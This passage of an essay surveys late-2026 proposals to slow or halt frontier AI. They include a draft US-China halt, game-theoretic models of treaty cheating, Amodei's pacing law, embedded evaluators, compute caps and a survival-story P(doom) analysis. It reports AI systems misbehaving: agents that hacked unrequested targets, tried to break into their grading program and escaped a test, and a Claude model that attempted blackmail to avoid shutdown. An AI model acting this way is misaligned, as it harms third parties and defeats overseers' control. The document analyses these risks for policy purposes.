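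Officials could abuse their powers to track most AI chips, monitor researchers and shut down data centres. Scher and colleagues reply that without a halt, a private company will probably build superintelligence, and perhaps one to ten people would control it. This concentration of power is a serious danger if those people can control the superintelligence. But the main argument for a halt is that nobody could control it, and the more likely that is, the less likely those few people are to gain lasting power. Narrow legal powers and openness would help to prevent officials from abusing the system, but would offer less protection if both council members wanted to abuse it.

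The draft has no expiry date. Scher and colleagues suggest that development might resume once researchers have spent years successfully solving AI control problems, experts agree that the methods work, strong protections against misuse exist, and countries have set up a globally monitored project. These conditions are more specific than those in the October 2025 statement, but researchers may struggle to show that their methods work on powerful systems that nobody is allowed to build. Scher and colleagues accept that leaders might eventually fear a secret project more than they fear ending the halt.

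### Is the window closing?

In August 2026, Barnett described 15 ways governments could lose their ability to restrain AI. He considers five of them almost impossible to reverse: better training methods, new kinds of AI, the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can operate on its own. Six others, including the spread of chips to places where nobody can track them, would be difficult to reverse. Most of the reversible ones are political, such as governments' refusal to allow inspections.

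Barnett also counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could greatly help to build a dangerous successor. Training a frontier model may require 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once a catastrophically dangerous model exists, governments have to monitor small clusters too, and nobody knows how to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. In their less intrusive plan, Scher and colleagues assumed that the models of August 2025 could not contribute much to building superintelligence. That assumption is much less safe for a halt that starts now, because Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it had met its threshold for automated research.

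Barnett cites estimates of progress in training methods that range from threefold to 60-fold a year. At the 60-fold rate, the hundredfold gap between the draft's lowest and highest limits would close in just over a year instead of four.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that even as each level of capability gets cheaper to reach, the most capable models are likely to remain in the hands of a few developers, as long as more computing power continues to bring better results. Regulators could still supervise those developers. This is less reassuring under a halt, because the leading developers would have to stop while cheaper methods let others catch up.

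Barnett thinks governments will get no reliable warning that they are about to lose control of the technology. In September 2026, the campaigner Andrea Miotti went further, arguing in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) that governments should act now instead of waiting for another warning shot. A day later, Aguirre (2026) responded in *Statement* to world leaders at the United Nations who had called for restraint. He welcomed their support for pacing and coordination but wanted practical solutions.

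An unknown deadline is a weak reason to impose a halt on any particular date, since people could have made the same argument ten years ago, but it is a better reason to take inexpensive precautions. Barnett recommends that governments record where chips are, require new ones to report their location, keep chip manufacturing concentrated and fund better monitoring. He also wants the United States and China to share information about their data centres and models.

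### An agreement with a clock

In Gan's model, a halt could become harder to maintain even if everyone obeys it. Two countries stop making their AI models more capable, with one six months behind the other. Their stocks of chips keep growing, and computing power doubles every six months. If the country that is behind secretly resumes development at the start of the halt, it needs 12 months to catch up. If it waits a year, it needs 8.6 months, and if it waits two years, it needs 5.7. The longer the halt has lasted, the less time its rival has to discover the cheating and respond.

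Gan then asks how much monitoring would deter a cheat. In his example, each country values cooperation at 2.5, successful cheating at 3.2 and an open race at 1. If inspectors catch the cheat in time, an open race begins. Cheating therefore doesn't pay when the probability p of catching it satisfies

3.2 × (1 − p) + 1 × p ≤ 2.5

so p must be at least about 32%. The less time inspectors have, the more monitoring they need to reach 32%. Neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from cooperation. With Gan's costs, the agreement is worthwhile only while inspectors have at least 6.9 months, which they do until about month 19 of the halt.

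| Change to Gan's example | Agreement is worthwhile until |
|---|---|
| No change | Month 18.9 |
| Restarting development in response takes one month | Month 14.8 |
| Both countries do the same safety research, under inspection | Month 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | Month 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Both countries have equal computing power, but one is still six months behind | Never |

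The months are only illustrative, since Gan chose the values himself. The last row is still a warning, because Chinese models have come close to American ones with far less investment.

A 32% chance of detection may deter a government that weighs the risks, but a country that cheats anyway still has a 68% chance of success. Anyone who believes that one secret superintelligence would be fatal needs a much stricter standard. Reducing the cheat's chance of success to 5% would take nearly eight times as much monitoring, which in Gan's example would cost more than four times what each country gains from cooperation.

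Deterrence also requires a believable threat to resume development. In the more dangerous scenario that Gan takes from the AI Futures Project, a race at the start of the halt carries an 80% risk of catastrophe. The leading country would rather let its rival cheat than join such a race, so its threat is not believable. After about six months of safety research, a race is safe enough to make the threat believable, but the agreement remains worthwhile only until about month 10.

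Governments could gain time by limiting the growth in computing power, and Scher and colleagues' draft lets the council do this by capping yearly chip production. They acknowledge that closing the factories and destroying existing chips could force a country to spend a decade or more building the equipment for a secret project, but they chose to keep the chips so that people could continue using existing AI.

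## Autumn 2026: AI companies propose to slow themselves down

An international halt can't begin until governments agree on one, but companies can slow down sooner. On 12 September 2026, Amodei, the head of a leading developer, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI companies must improve their models more slowly so that safety work can keep up. Pacing, as he uses the term, means that companies keep training models but take enough time to make each one safe, and that outsiders confirm they have done so.

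Amodei gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building their successors (recursive self-improvement). He feared that people would soon be unable to understand or control systems that improved so quickly. The second was the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. They hacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to break into the program that graded their work. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with the same tendencies could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

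Amodei still thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense, because nobody could have used the time well. Models then could not act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so studying them to prevent dangerous behaviour was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and he expects that another year or two of study could greatly reduce the risk. This is a good reason to prefer a delay now to one in 2023. But it depends on companies being able to study these models without losing control of them, and OpenAI's agents escaped during a test.

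Amodei's plan has three steps, which may overlap.

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company gives outside experts continuing access similar to an employee's, so that they can check its safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models. Anthropic committed itself to this step immediately.
2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the speed of AI progress. Some agreements of this kind would be legally difficult without government support.
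3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk both responded favourably. Parekh (2026), in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*, reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also agreed within hours, that Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia disagreed, and that Washington called the idea a hoax. Agreeing did not commit any of these executives to anything. Musk also signed the 2023 pause letter and announced a new AI company four months later.

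### Five principles for a law

On 30 November Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles, which would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

- **Risk assessment.** A company must assess the risks each time it begins to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and must disclose serious incidents.
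- **Testing and auditing.** Government agencies, or private organisations that they license, test the models. The government can block a release, and can also block training or internal use.
- **Embedded evaluators.** The access that Anthropic offered voluntarily becomes compulsory for every frontier company.
- **A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.** A company must wait before it uses a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would begin at 60 to 90 days, and an agency could lengthen it substantially.
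- **Pacing the frontier.** A company may not train or deploy a model above certain capability thresholds unless its safety and security have improved to match.

These principles cover training and internal use as well as release, so they close a gap in the aviation-style testing that Amodei proposed in June.

Amodei also wants a federal law to set a minimum standard that states can exceed in most areas. He doesn't want compliance with it to protect companies from lawsuits over harm they cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agrees on both points. He is less convinced by Amodei's strategy of building frontier models to set an example for other companies. Amodei concedes that being ahead speeds up the whole field, and Mowshowitz thinks the example is still far too weak to justify the speedup.

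### What Anthropic did by itself

Anthropic applied a short version of the speed limit to itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research meant to make future models more capable. Safety and security researchers can use it during that time.

The company also postponed its next model's pretraining, the initial stage of training, from November to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to run it. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay, which would last at least six weeks and could be extended.

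According to Parekh, Anthropic also suspended the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities work to alignment, security and safeguards, and was moving over 100 more. Amodei describes the voluntary steps as experiments, so Anthropic can end them at any time.

Amodei called the six-week delay a substantial sacrifice. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports his reasoning that American developers are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. On those figures, the delay could use up between a ninth and a quarter of the American lead over China. Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks earlier, and its share price rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement.

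The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) is scathing in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, which compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h near the Grand Canyon in thick fog. He had read the September essay as a proposal to slow down to 50, which he already thought reckless, but concluded that 85 would have been more accurate. He supposes, optimistically in his view, that six more generations of Anthropic's models follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, which makes six waits of 14 days, or 84 days in total.

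### Evaluators inside, and worried staff

Anthropic's reports on its own models are already hundreds of pages long. But Amodei admitted in September that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". In *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*, Ball (2026) takes this as confirmation that a long report is not necessarily complete. Embedded evaluators are supposed to solve this problem.

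In October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR employees this kind of access. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

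Such access allowed METR to estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, although the company redacted much of the most informative evidence. Evaluators can warn the public about a problem, but they have no power to stop it.

*Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 24 November, reported that many people at the two companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. The article draws on more than two dozen sources. Both companies reportedly had models far more powerful than their public ones, and had struggled to contain or control them in internal tests. Some insiders thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted training to stop.

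The sources are anonymous, so it is hard to judge how common these fears are. If they are justified, keeping the models inside the companies is not enough, as Anthropic acknowledged in its response. An unreleased model can still escape or help build a more dangerous successor.

### Three ways to slow down

Leicht (2026) complains in *Putting Pacing Into Practice* that nobody knows what pacing means in practice, so opponents attack ideas that supporters don't hold, and supporters promise benefits that pacing might not bring. The main pacing proposals act on different parts of AI development.

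| Method | What it restricts | What a company can still do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting period | Using a new model to make later ones more capable | Train the model, sell it and study its safety | Telling capabilities research from other work |
| Cap on research compute | Chips for experiments and training that improve capabilities | Serve customers and do safety research | Checking what the chips are doing |
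| Capability thresholds | Models whose safety has not kept up with their abilities | Go at full speed below the threshold | Showing that a very capable model is safe |

**Waiting periods** weaken the feedback that makes AI progress accelerate. Suppose each new model requires as much research as a company can now do in 12 months, and doubles the speed of research once the company starts using it. A two-month wait then has the following effect.

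| Model | Finished without a wait | Finished with a two-month wait |
|---|---|---|
| First | Month 12 | Month 12 |
| Second | Month 18 | Month 19 |
| Third | Month 21 | Month 23 |
| Fourth | Month 22.5 | Month 25.5 |

Research continues during the wait, but at half the speed that the new model would allow, so each two-month wait sets the company back one month. The delays add up from one model to the next. The wait also gives safety researchers time with each model before it can influence the next one, which matters if a misaligned model might sabotage research or pass its goals to its successor.

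A company could try to avoid such a law by introducing many small improvements, because Amodei would apply the wait to models with "significantly greater capabilities". In August, *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) suggested a stricter version, under which companies could use only models that had finished training at least nine months earlier.

**A cap on research compute** limits how much computing power a company can use to make AI more capable. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) describes how one could work. A company would log every job that runs on its chips, and people and AI systems would sort the jobs by whether they contribute to capabilities. An independent auditor would check the totals before the company published them. In the paper's example, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research, 19%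 for serving customers and 4% for other research. Under a cap, it would shift much of the 64% to customers and safety.

Sorting safety research from capabilities research is difficult because some work improves both. Larsen and Dean would count all such work towards the cap, which makes cheating harder but could also discourage some of the most useful safety research.

A percentage cap allows more computing power for capabilities research as a company buys more chips. Cutting the share from 64% to 15% removes more than three quarters of the computing power available for that research. But if the company's total computing power quadruples every year, 15% of it will match the original amount after little more than a year, and growth will continue about a year behind schedule. A cap on the absolute amount would avoid this, though it would get harder to enforce as chips became cheaper.

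**Capability thresholds** act on individual models. In one common version, a company must convince outside auditors that a model will not cause harm or escape human control, and must stop development if it can't. Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, objects that a spy could steal research methods even from a company that never deploys a dangerous model. Westover also argues that companies should start slowing down well before their models become dangerous, because slowing down may work less well than expected. A third objection is that companies have a reason to avoid difficult tests if they know a bad result will stop them.

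Westover's most serious objection is that nobody yet knows how to show that a model capable of great harm is safe. Auditors would have to rely on judgement while under heavy commercial pressure to approve, and a company might then carry on as before with official approval. Amodei's version avoids some of these problems because it covers training and requires better security as well as safety, but someone would still have to decide when safety has improved enough.

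Lifland and colleagues nevertheless consider a limit on risk the best option in the long run, because it would reward companies for choosing safer methods. Their example is a rule requiring companies to keep the existential risk they impose below 1% each month. A company that stayed just within that limit would still impose a risk of about 11% over a year, and nobody can currently measure such risks precisely enough to enforce the rule.

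### How much delay?

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, has tried to estimate how long some of these measures would delay dangerous AI. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) uses two milestones. A "superhuman AI researcher" is as good at AI research as the best humans and can automate it completely. A "top-expert-dominating AI" can automate nearly all white-collar work. The table gives Lifland's median estimates and Larsen and Dean's rougher estimate for a compute cap.

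| Measure | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| 14-day waiting period | About 2 weeks for the superhuman AI researcher, 4 weeks for top-expert-dominating AI |
| 60 to 90-day waiting period | About 2 months for the superhuman AI researcher, 3.5 to 5 months for top-expert-dominating AI |
| One six-week delay to pretraining | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities |
| Capabilities research limited to 15% of compute | About a year for the "intelligence explosion", when AI rapidly improves itself |

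The estimates for the longer waiting period assume that it starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model, which Lifland calls generous. The estimates for the 14-day period assume that Anthropic keeps to it throughout the acceleration. The compute cap would also start in January 2027.

The range of possible results around the medians is very wide. The medians come from a model of how quickly AI will take over AI research, and the group has had to revise its forecasts substantially before. The ranking of the measures is more believable than the number of weeks. For example, a waiting period applies again with every new model, whereas Anthropic has delayed pretraining only once, and its researchers kept working during the delay. Lifland thinks his figure of two to three days is slightly too low.

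That figure is an incomplete measure of the pretraining delay, because Anthropic wanted the time mainly for security and alignment. Six weeks of good security work could prevent a theft even if the next model arrives almost on schedule. To judge the delay, outsiders would need to know what the company achieved during it, and embedded evaluators could tell them.

### Slowing down at the right moment

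Most of these proposals would take effect as soon as possible. In *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary?*, Calero argues that when a slowdown happens matters as much as how long it lasts. Calero describes a "critical window" when models are similar enough to dangerous ones that studying them is informative, but are not yet very dangerous themselves. On this view, a good policy gives people as much time as possible in that window.

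Suppose models would normally take 12 months to pass through the window. A six-month pause that ends before the window opens would delay it by six months, but researchers would still have only 12 months inside it, or fewer if an overhang makes progress jump after the pause. Halving the speed of progress inside the window would give them 24 months.

Since nobody knows exactly when the window will open, Calero prefers restrictions that regulators can adjust. They come in layers:

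- a firm cap on each company's total research compute, for dangers that could appear suddenly;
- a tax on research compute below the cap, which rises with use, for harms that grow gradually;
- a limit on the size of any single training run, in case a company puts all its permitted compute into one.

The cap on research matters most because final training runs use only about a tenth of research compute, according to an estimate for one company in one year. A company with an approved safety case could earn a higher cap, which would give it a commercial reason to invest in safety. Calero would address unemployment separately with a tax on AI use that rises with a model's capability.

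Companies might evade the cap by labelling research as customer service or by splitting into several firms. A cap that binds only the leaders would also let others catch up.

Calero is unsure that AI will ever need to slow down, but accepts that a pause could be right in some situations, for example if a danger appears abruptly, without useful warning signs, or if preparation takes so long that slowing down would not leave enough time. If Amodei is right that current models are "an almost endless gold mine of insight", the critical window may already have opened, in which case a pause would no longer come too early.

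### Is a domestic slowdown enough?

Amodei believes the right choices could make the risks "very small". Lifland agrees with much of the proposed law but doubts it could achieve this without China. They disagree largely about how long the safety work will take, and nobody has the evidence to settle this yet. Amodei hopes an extra year or two would bring great improvements, while Lifland thinks making superintelligence safe with high confidence will take many years, even if AI helps with the research.

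An American lead of 6 to 12 months is too short for Lifland's purpose and uncomfortably short for Amodei's. If a waiting period delayed American companies by 3.5 to 5 months and Chinese companies kept their speed, the lead would shrink to between 1 and 8.5 months. A one-year delay from a compute cap would eliminate it.

Chinese companies might slow down too. Lifland and colleagues point out that these companies train their models partly on the outputs of American ones and could steal American methods, so weaker American models would leave them less to copy. If a five-month American delay slowed Chinese companies by two and a half months, a six-month American lead would shrink to three and a half months instead of one. Amodei would also tighten export controls on chips. He also welcomed a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which the White House arranged in September, but the hotline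 does not limit what either country builds.

Lifland would go further and pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious. The American government would then try to negotiate an international slowdown or a halt like the one in MIRI's draft agreement. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as they had to. An early pause is more convincing than a promise to stop later, because American companies give up progress immediately. But the United States would lose some of its lead before anyone knew whether China would respond.

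### Is a pause feasible?

Amodei calls pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He says, however, that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cites Anthropic's view that a meaningful slowdown or pause would need agreement among several well-funded laboratories in more than one country. In Scientific American, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa gave a slowdown "zero chance" because he thought Musk would never take part and Amodei wanted to keep going at full speed. Musk's favourable response in September and Anthropic's delay count slightly against this prediction, but no competitor has yet promised to slow down by a stated amount.

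These are mostly objections to a voluntary or worldwide pause. Lifland and colleagues think the US government could already impose a domestic pause with almost no preparation, by requiring companies to use all their computing power to serve customers. The government showed in June that it could force a company to withdraw a model within a day. A domestic pause lacks political support, in large part because of the fear of falling behind China.

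Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want Congress to impose one anyway. Their *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI until a new federal agency has rules and a review process in place. People who break the law could spend up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty". The bill would also make it American policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence.

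The bill defines superintelligence unusually broadly, as any system that matches human performance across a wide range of tasks or could easily be modified to do so. The leading models of December 2026 might already qualify, so the permanent ban could apply to products people use every day, and the agency would supervise their destruction. A narrower definition would face the same difficulty as the October 2025 statement, since nobody can identify a superintelligence before training it.

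The pause has no fixed end either. It would last until the agency was running, so opponents could prolong it by delaying the agency's budget or appointments.

Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that the bill was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress. President Trump had also resisted calls for more oversight. Several employees of leading AI companies endorsed the bill, including a software engineer at Google DeepMind who considered an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the present course. Sanders compared the agreement that would be needed with China to the nuclear treaty Ronald Reagan negotiated with Mikhail Gorbachev. The balance of power in Washington will shift after November's elections, which may improve the prospects for new restrictions, but a president who opposes them can still veto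 a law.

The bill's supporters think Amodei's plan leaves the main danger in place. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that AI safety experts warned Amodei's legislation would still allow dangerous progress, and Casar repeated his call to ban AI "too powerful for humans to control".

### Who should set the pace?

The political scientist Dave Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the AI industry design its own regulation. He argues that all three steps of the September plan would benefit Anthropic, and that the company could revise them if they got in its way. Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares at the time, and Amodei did not postpone the sale despite his concern.

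Karpf focuses on the embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks, but banks accept supervisors because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. Karpf expects that evaluators without that power behind them will be more like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to expose fraud at the energy company Enron. Pay is another problem. If evaluators earn a fifth of what the engineers beside them earn, many will eventually apply for jobs at the company. If they earn as much as the engineers, the money may come from people who have invested in the company.

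Amodei's November outline answers part of this, since it would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block a model. METR also published an awkward finding about Anthropic, which is modest evidence against complete capture. But the problem of pay remains, and a public regulator would have it too. Karpf cites Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who thinks the commission could already do much more to hold AI companies responsible for harm. That would not require a new law, though it mostly works after the harm has occurred.

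In September 2026, the political theorist Hélène Landemore argued for a citizens' assembly in the magazine Noema. Organisers of such assemblies typically choose members of the public by lot, let them question experts with opposing views, and ask them to agree on recommendations. The people chosen have no share in an AI company and seldom hope to work for one, so they are harder to capture than evaluators or regulators. They would still depend on experts to explain the technology, and many of the best-informed experts work for the companies.

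An assembly that meets for several months is also too slow to approve individual models. It is better suited to questions that will remain open for years, such as how much risk of catastrophe people should accept in return for faster cures. Amodei wrote in September that society must have a say in how people use AI, and that a slower pace would leave more time for public deliberation. His legislative outline gives the decisions to agencies, licensed testers and evaluators, and an assembly's recommendations would not bind them unless Congress wrote that into the law.

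## How the five responses are combined, and where they conflict

Amodei's plan would slow AI down through legislation and independent tests and use the time for safety research, so it draws on at least three of the five responses. Most serious proposals also combine several responses. The table lists nine of them from the fastest to the slowest.

| Proposal | Speed of AI | Who directs it | Reason for the placing |
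|---|---|---|---|
| Andreessen's techno-optimism | As fast as possible | Markets | He trusts prices and competition more than planners |
| Aschenbrenner's national race | As fast as possible | The US government | He wants a decisive lead over China |
| Defensive acceleration | Faster for protective technology | Many funders and inventors | Buterin fears concentrated power as well as delay |
| If-then commitments | Unchanged until tests find a danger | The developer | Each company sets its own thresholds |
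| EU AI Act | As fast as the rules permit | The European Commission | It can withdraw a model but sets no limit on training |
| Amodei's pacing law | Slower | US agencies and licensed testers | Companies must wait before using new models for research |
| MIRI's draft halt | Stopped above a set limit | A council of the United States and China | One secret superintelligence could be fatal |
| Krueger's removal of AI chips | Backwards | States that control the supply chain | Nobody can race without the hardware |
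| Post-growth | Backwards for resource-hungry AI | Citizens and states | AI should serve needs instead of growth |

People who agree on how fast AI should advance may disagree about who should direct it. Andreessen and Aschenbrenner both want rapid progress, but Andreessen relies on markets and Aschenbrenner on a government. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) describes two official versions of the government-led view. A 2025 US executive order treats AI as a race that America must win and regulation as a possible obstacle, while China makes AI part of central economic planning.

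Degrowth would slow AI development and a state-run race would accelerate it, but both require a government strong enough to overrule the market. O'Neill and colleagues suggest that states might nationalise the main laboratories, and a national race could easily lead to the same step. A government that took over the laboratories to shrink them would own much of what it needed for a race, and its successor could use them for one.

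None of the nine proposals relies on market forces alone to slow AI development. A collapse in AI investment could slow it, but companies would speed up again when investment recovered.

### Pairs that help each other

Slowing down and preparing work better together. Suppose hospitals need six years to secure their computers, and an AI that could attack them all is four years away. Delaying the AI by a year or finishing the repairs a year early would, alone, still leave the hospitals exposed for a year, but doing both would secure them by the time the AI arrives. Preparation also helps people decide when to slow down, because a test for dangerous abilities can trigger a pause when it is needed rather than a year too early.

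Regulation can make a slowdown apply to everyone, which removes the objection that only careful developers would hold back. A slowdown also helps regulators, because rules that take two years to come into force are less out of date if training compute has grown fourfold in that time instead of sixteenfold.

The third pair, which Bostrom had in mind in 2002, combines speeding up protective technology with delaying dangerous technology. This is easy when the two use different resources, as air filters and frontier models do. It is harder when both need the same chips, because a cap on AI research could also slow the models that find and repair software flaws. Regulators could exempt defensive work, but companies could use any exemption to hide other research.

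### Pairs that conflict

Decreasing and accelerating the same AI systems are incompatible, since every new data centre adds to what somebody would later have to dismantle. But a person could want to decrease one technology and accelerate another, for example by having fewer AI chips and much faster vaccine development, although losing the chips would hurt some vaccine research.

National racing conflicts with an international halt because a race rewards secrecy and a large lead, while a halt requires countries to open their data centres to inspection and give up the advantage they hoped to gain. A government that builds up its laboratories while negotiating a halt also gives the other side a reason to doubt its promises. Removing most of the world's chips makes this conflict worse, because a secret stock of chips gives a larger advantage when nobody else has one.

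A paper that sorts responses to AI by how each might save humanity describes a less obvious conflict between preventing accidents and winning support for a ban.

### Four ways to survive

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, start from an argument with two premises.

1. AI systems will become extremely powerful.
2. If AI systems become extremely powerful, they will destroy humanity.

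If both claims are true, AI will destroy humanity, so anyone with a hopeful forecast has to deny at least one of them. "Destroy" here covers extinction, a drastic fall in population that lasts for thousands of years, and the loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. It does not cover a world in which AI governs but leaves people free in their private lives. The paper considers the next few thousand years, a much longer period than most of the plans in this debate cover.

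The first two stories in the table deny the first premise, and the other two deny the second.

| Story | What saves humanity | Main difficulty | What it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Nobody can work out how to build AI that powerful | Money, talent and AI-assisted research keep pushing AI forward | Work on lesser harms, such as misinformation |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Each developer gains by continuing, and all share the risk | Using accidents to win support for a ban |
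| Alignment | AI's goals give it no reason to destroy people | AI may compete with people for resources and resist their control | Alignment research, and treating AI systems well |
| Oversight | People detect dangerous AI and disable it | Fallible safeguards have to work almost perfectly for a very long time | Better monitoring and reliable ways to shut AI down |

Someone who expects a technical plateau has little reason to fear that acceleration will cause extinction, though the paper argues that even AI no smarter than people might be dangerous if millions of copies ran the economy and the weapons. A permanent halt and the proposals to remove AI's hardware both aim at the cultural plateau. Alignment and oversight fit best with anticipation and regulation, and a slowdown gives both more time.

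Alignment can succeed even if AI systems are indifferent to humanity, so long as they have no wish to destroy it. But Cappelen and colleagues doubt that indifference would last. If such systems flew off into space, companies would go back to developing AI that stayed and did its job. Oversight has a similar weakness, since a good safety record encourages developers to build more powerful systems.

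The argument about accidents rests on an imagined case in which a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Because the city survives, nobody restricts research, and in 2040 a stronger AI gets past the same safeguards and destroys humanity. If the first AI had destroyed the city, governments might have banned the research in time.

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that people who hope for a ban should prepare to make political use of accidents. They add that these people may have reason to prefer liability after an accident to licensing before a release, because licensing prevents more accidents. The cultural plateau therefore conflicts with most of the regulation and testing that other worried people support.

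An accident also has to be large and clearly caused by AI, and developers must not be able to blame it on a feature they can easily fix. The *Hindenburg* disaster ended the development of airships, but nobody bans cars, even though they kill more than a million people a year.

### Multiplying the chances

The four stories can also serve as four layers of protection, any one of which is enough. Let a, b, c and d be the chances that a technical plateau, a ban, alignment and oversight succeed, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier layers have failed. The probability that AI destroys humanity, often called P(doom), is then

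P(doom) = (1 − a) × (1 − b) × (1 − c) × (1 − d)

The next table works through two of the paper's sets of numbers, one for somebody whose main hope is alignment and one for somebody whose main hope is a ban.

| Layer | Hopes for alignment: chance of success | Risk left | Hopes for a ban: chance of success | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | 10% | 90% | 5% | 95% |
| Ban | 20% | 72% | 30% | 66.5% |
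| Alignment | 50% | 36% | 20% | 53.2% |
| Oversight | 40% | 21.6% | 10% | 47.9% |

Modest disagreements about each layer lead to large ones about P(doom), because the layers' chances of failure are multiplied together. An optimist who gives every layer a 90% chance of working gets a P(doom) of 0.01%, while a pessimist who gives each 10% gets 66%, which is more than 6,500 times higher. Cappelen and colleagues consider the optimist's confidence unreasonable. To keep the risk below 5%, even someone who is 80% sure that one kind of plateau or the other will happen must be at least 75% sure that alignment or oversight would work.

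The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much improving each response would reduce P(doom). For the person who hopes for alignment, raising its chance of success by ten percentage points reduces P(doom) from 21.6% to 17.3%, while the same increase for a ban reduces it only to 18.9%. For the person who hopes for a ban, improving the ban helps more, because ten points reduce P(doom) most in the layer already considered most likely to work. Two people could therefore agree on the method but fund rival campaigns. The formula leaves out how hard each layer is to improve, and some will be much easier than others.

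We can use the same calculation to test the argument about accidents. Suppose better monitoring raises the first person's estimate for oversight from 40% to 50% but prevents accidents that might have led to a ban. The monitoring lowers P(doom) unless it cuts the chance of a ban from 20% to less than 4%. This calculation leaves out the benefit of saving the people whom the accidents would have killed.

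People can easily misjudge the later layers, because they must imagine that the earlier ones have failed. An AI with hostile goals would try to deceive its overseers, so oversight is harder once alignment has failed. If oversight's real chance of success after that failure were 10% instead of 40%, the first person's P(doom) would be 32%.

### What the critics said

In their replies to four published criticisms, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne partly accept Leonard Dung's objection that their list of stories is incomplete. For example, many superhuman AI systems might exist at once, and the well-behaved ones might restrain the others. An incomplete list would give only an upper limit on the risk. They accept Dung's example as a possible fifth story, but think the original four cover most of the likely ways to survive. Still, if the fifth story had a 30% chance of success, the two results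 above would fall from 21.6% to 15.1% and from 47.9% to 33.5%.

Rory Svarc defended alignment by pointing out that countries have conflicting goals and seek power, yet rarely wipe each other out. The reply is that countries are deterred by what their rivals can do to them, and people may have no way to deter a superintelligence. Cappelen and colleagues also cite newer evidence that alignment is unsolved, including tests in which a Claude model tried to blackmail its supervisor to avoid being shut down. These tests show that models can misbehave, but they are weak evidence of how often a far more capable system would.

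Kate Vredenburgh raised the problem of dangers that build up gradually. A precautionary rule forbids policies with a serious enough chance of very great harm, but no single year of AI development might look dangerous enough to break it. The answer is that each year of development makes further development harder to stop, because society comes to depend on AI, and that this should count as part of that year's risk. This answer is sound in principle, but it doesn't tell a government when to act.

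Sterri and Skjelbred proposed fast automation as a route to a ban. Cappelen and colleagues reply that they know of no good example of labour unrest leading to a permanent ban, though New Jersey still forbids drivers to pump their own petrol under a law partly motivated by fears of automation. Discontented American workers also have little influence over Chinese policy. Cappelen and colleagues insist that they never supported causing accidents, or allowing them in any morally relevant sense. That is hard to reconcile with their suggestion that liability may be preferable to licensing because it prevents fewer accidents.

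### Pause, negotiate and keep a fallback

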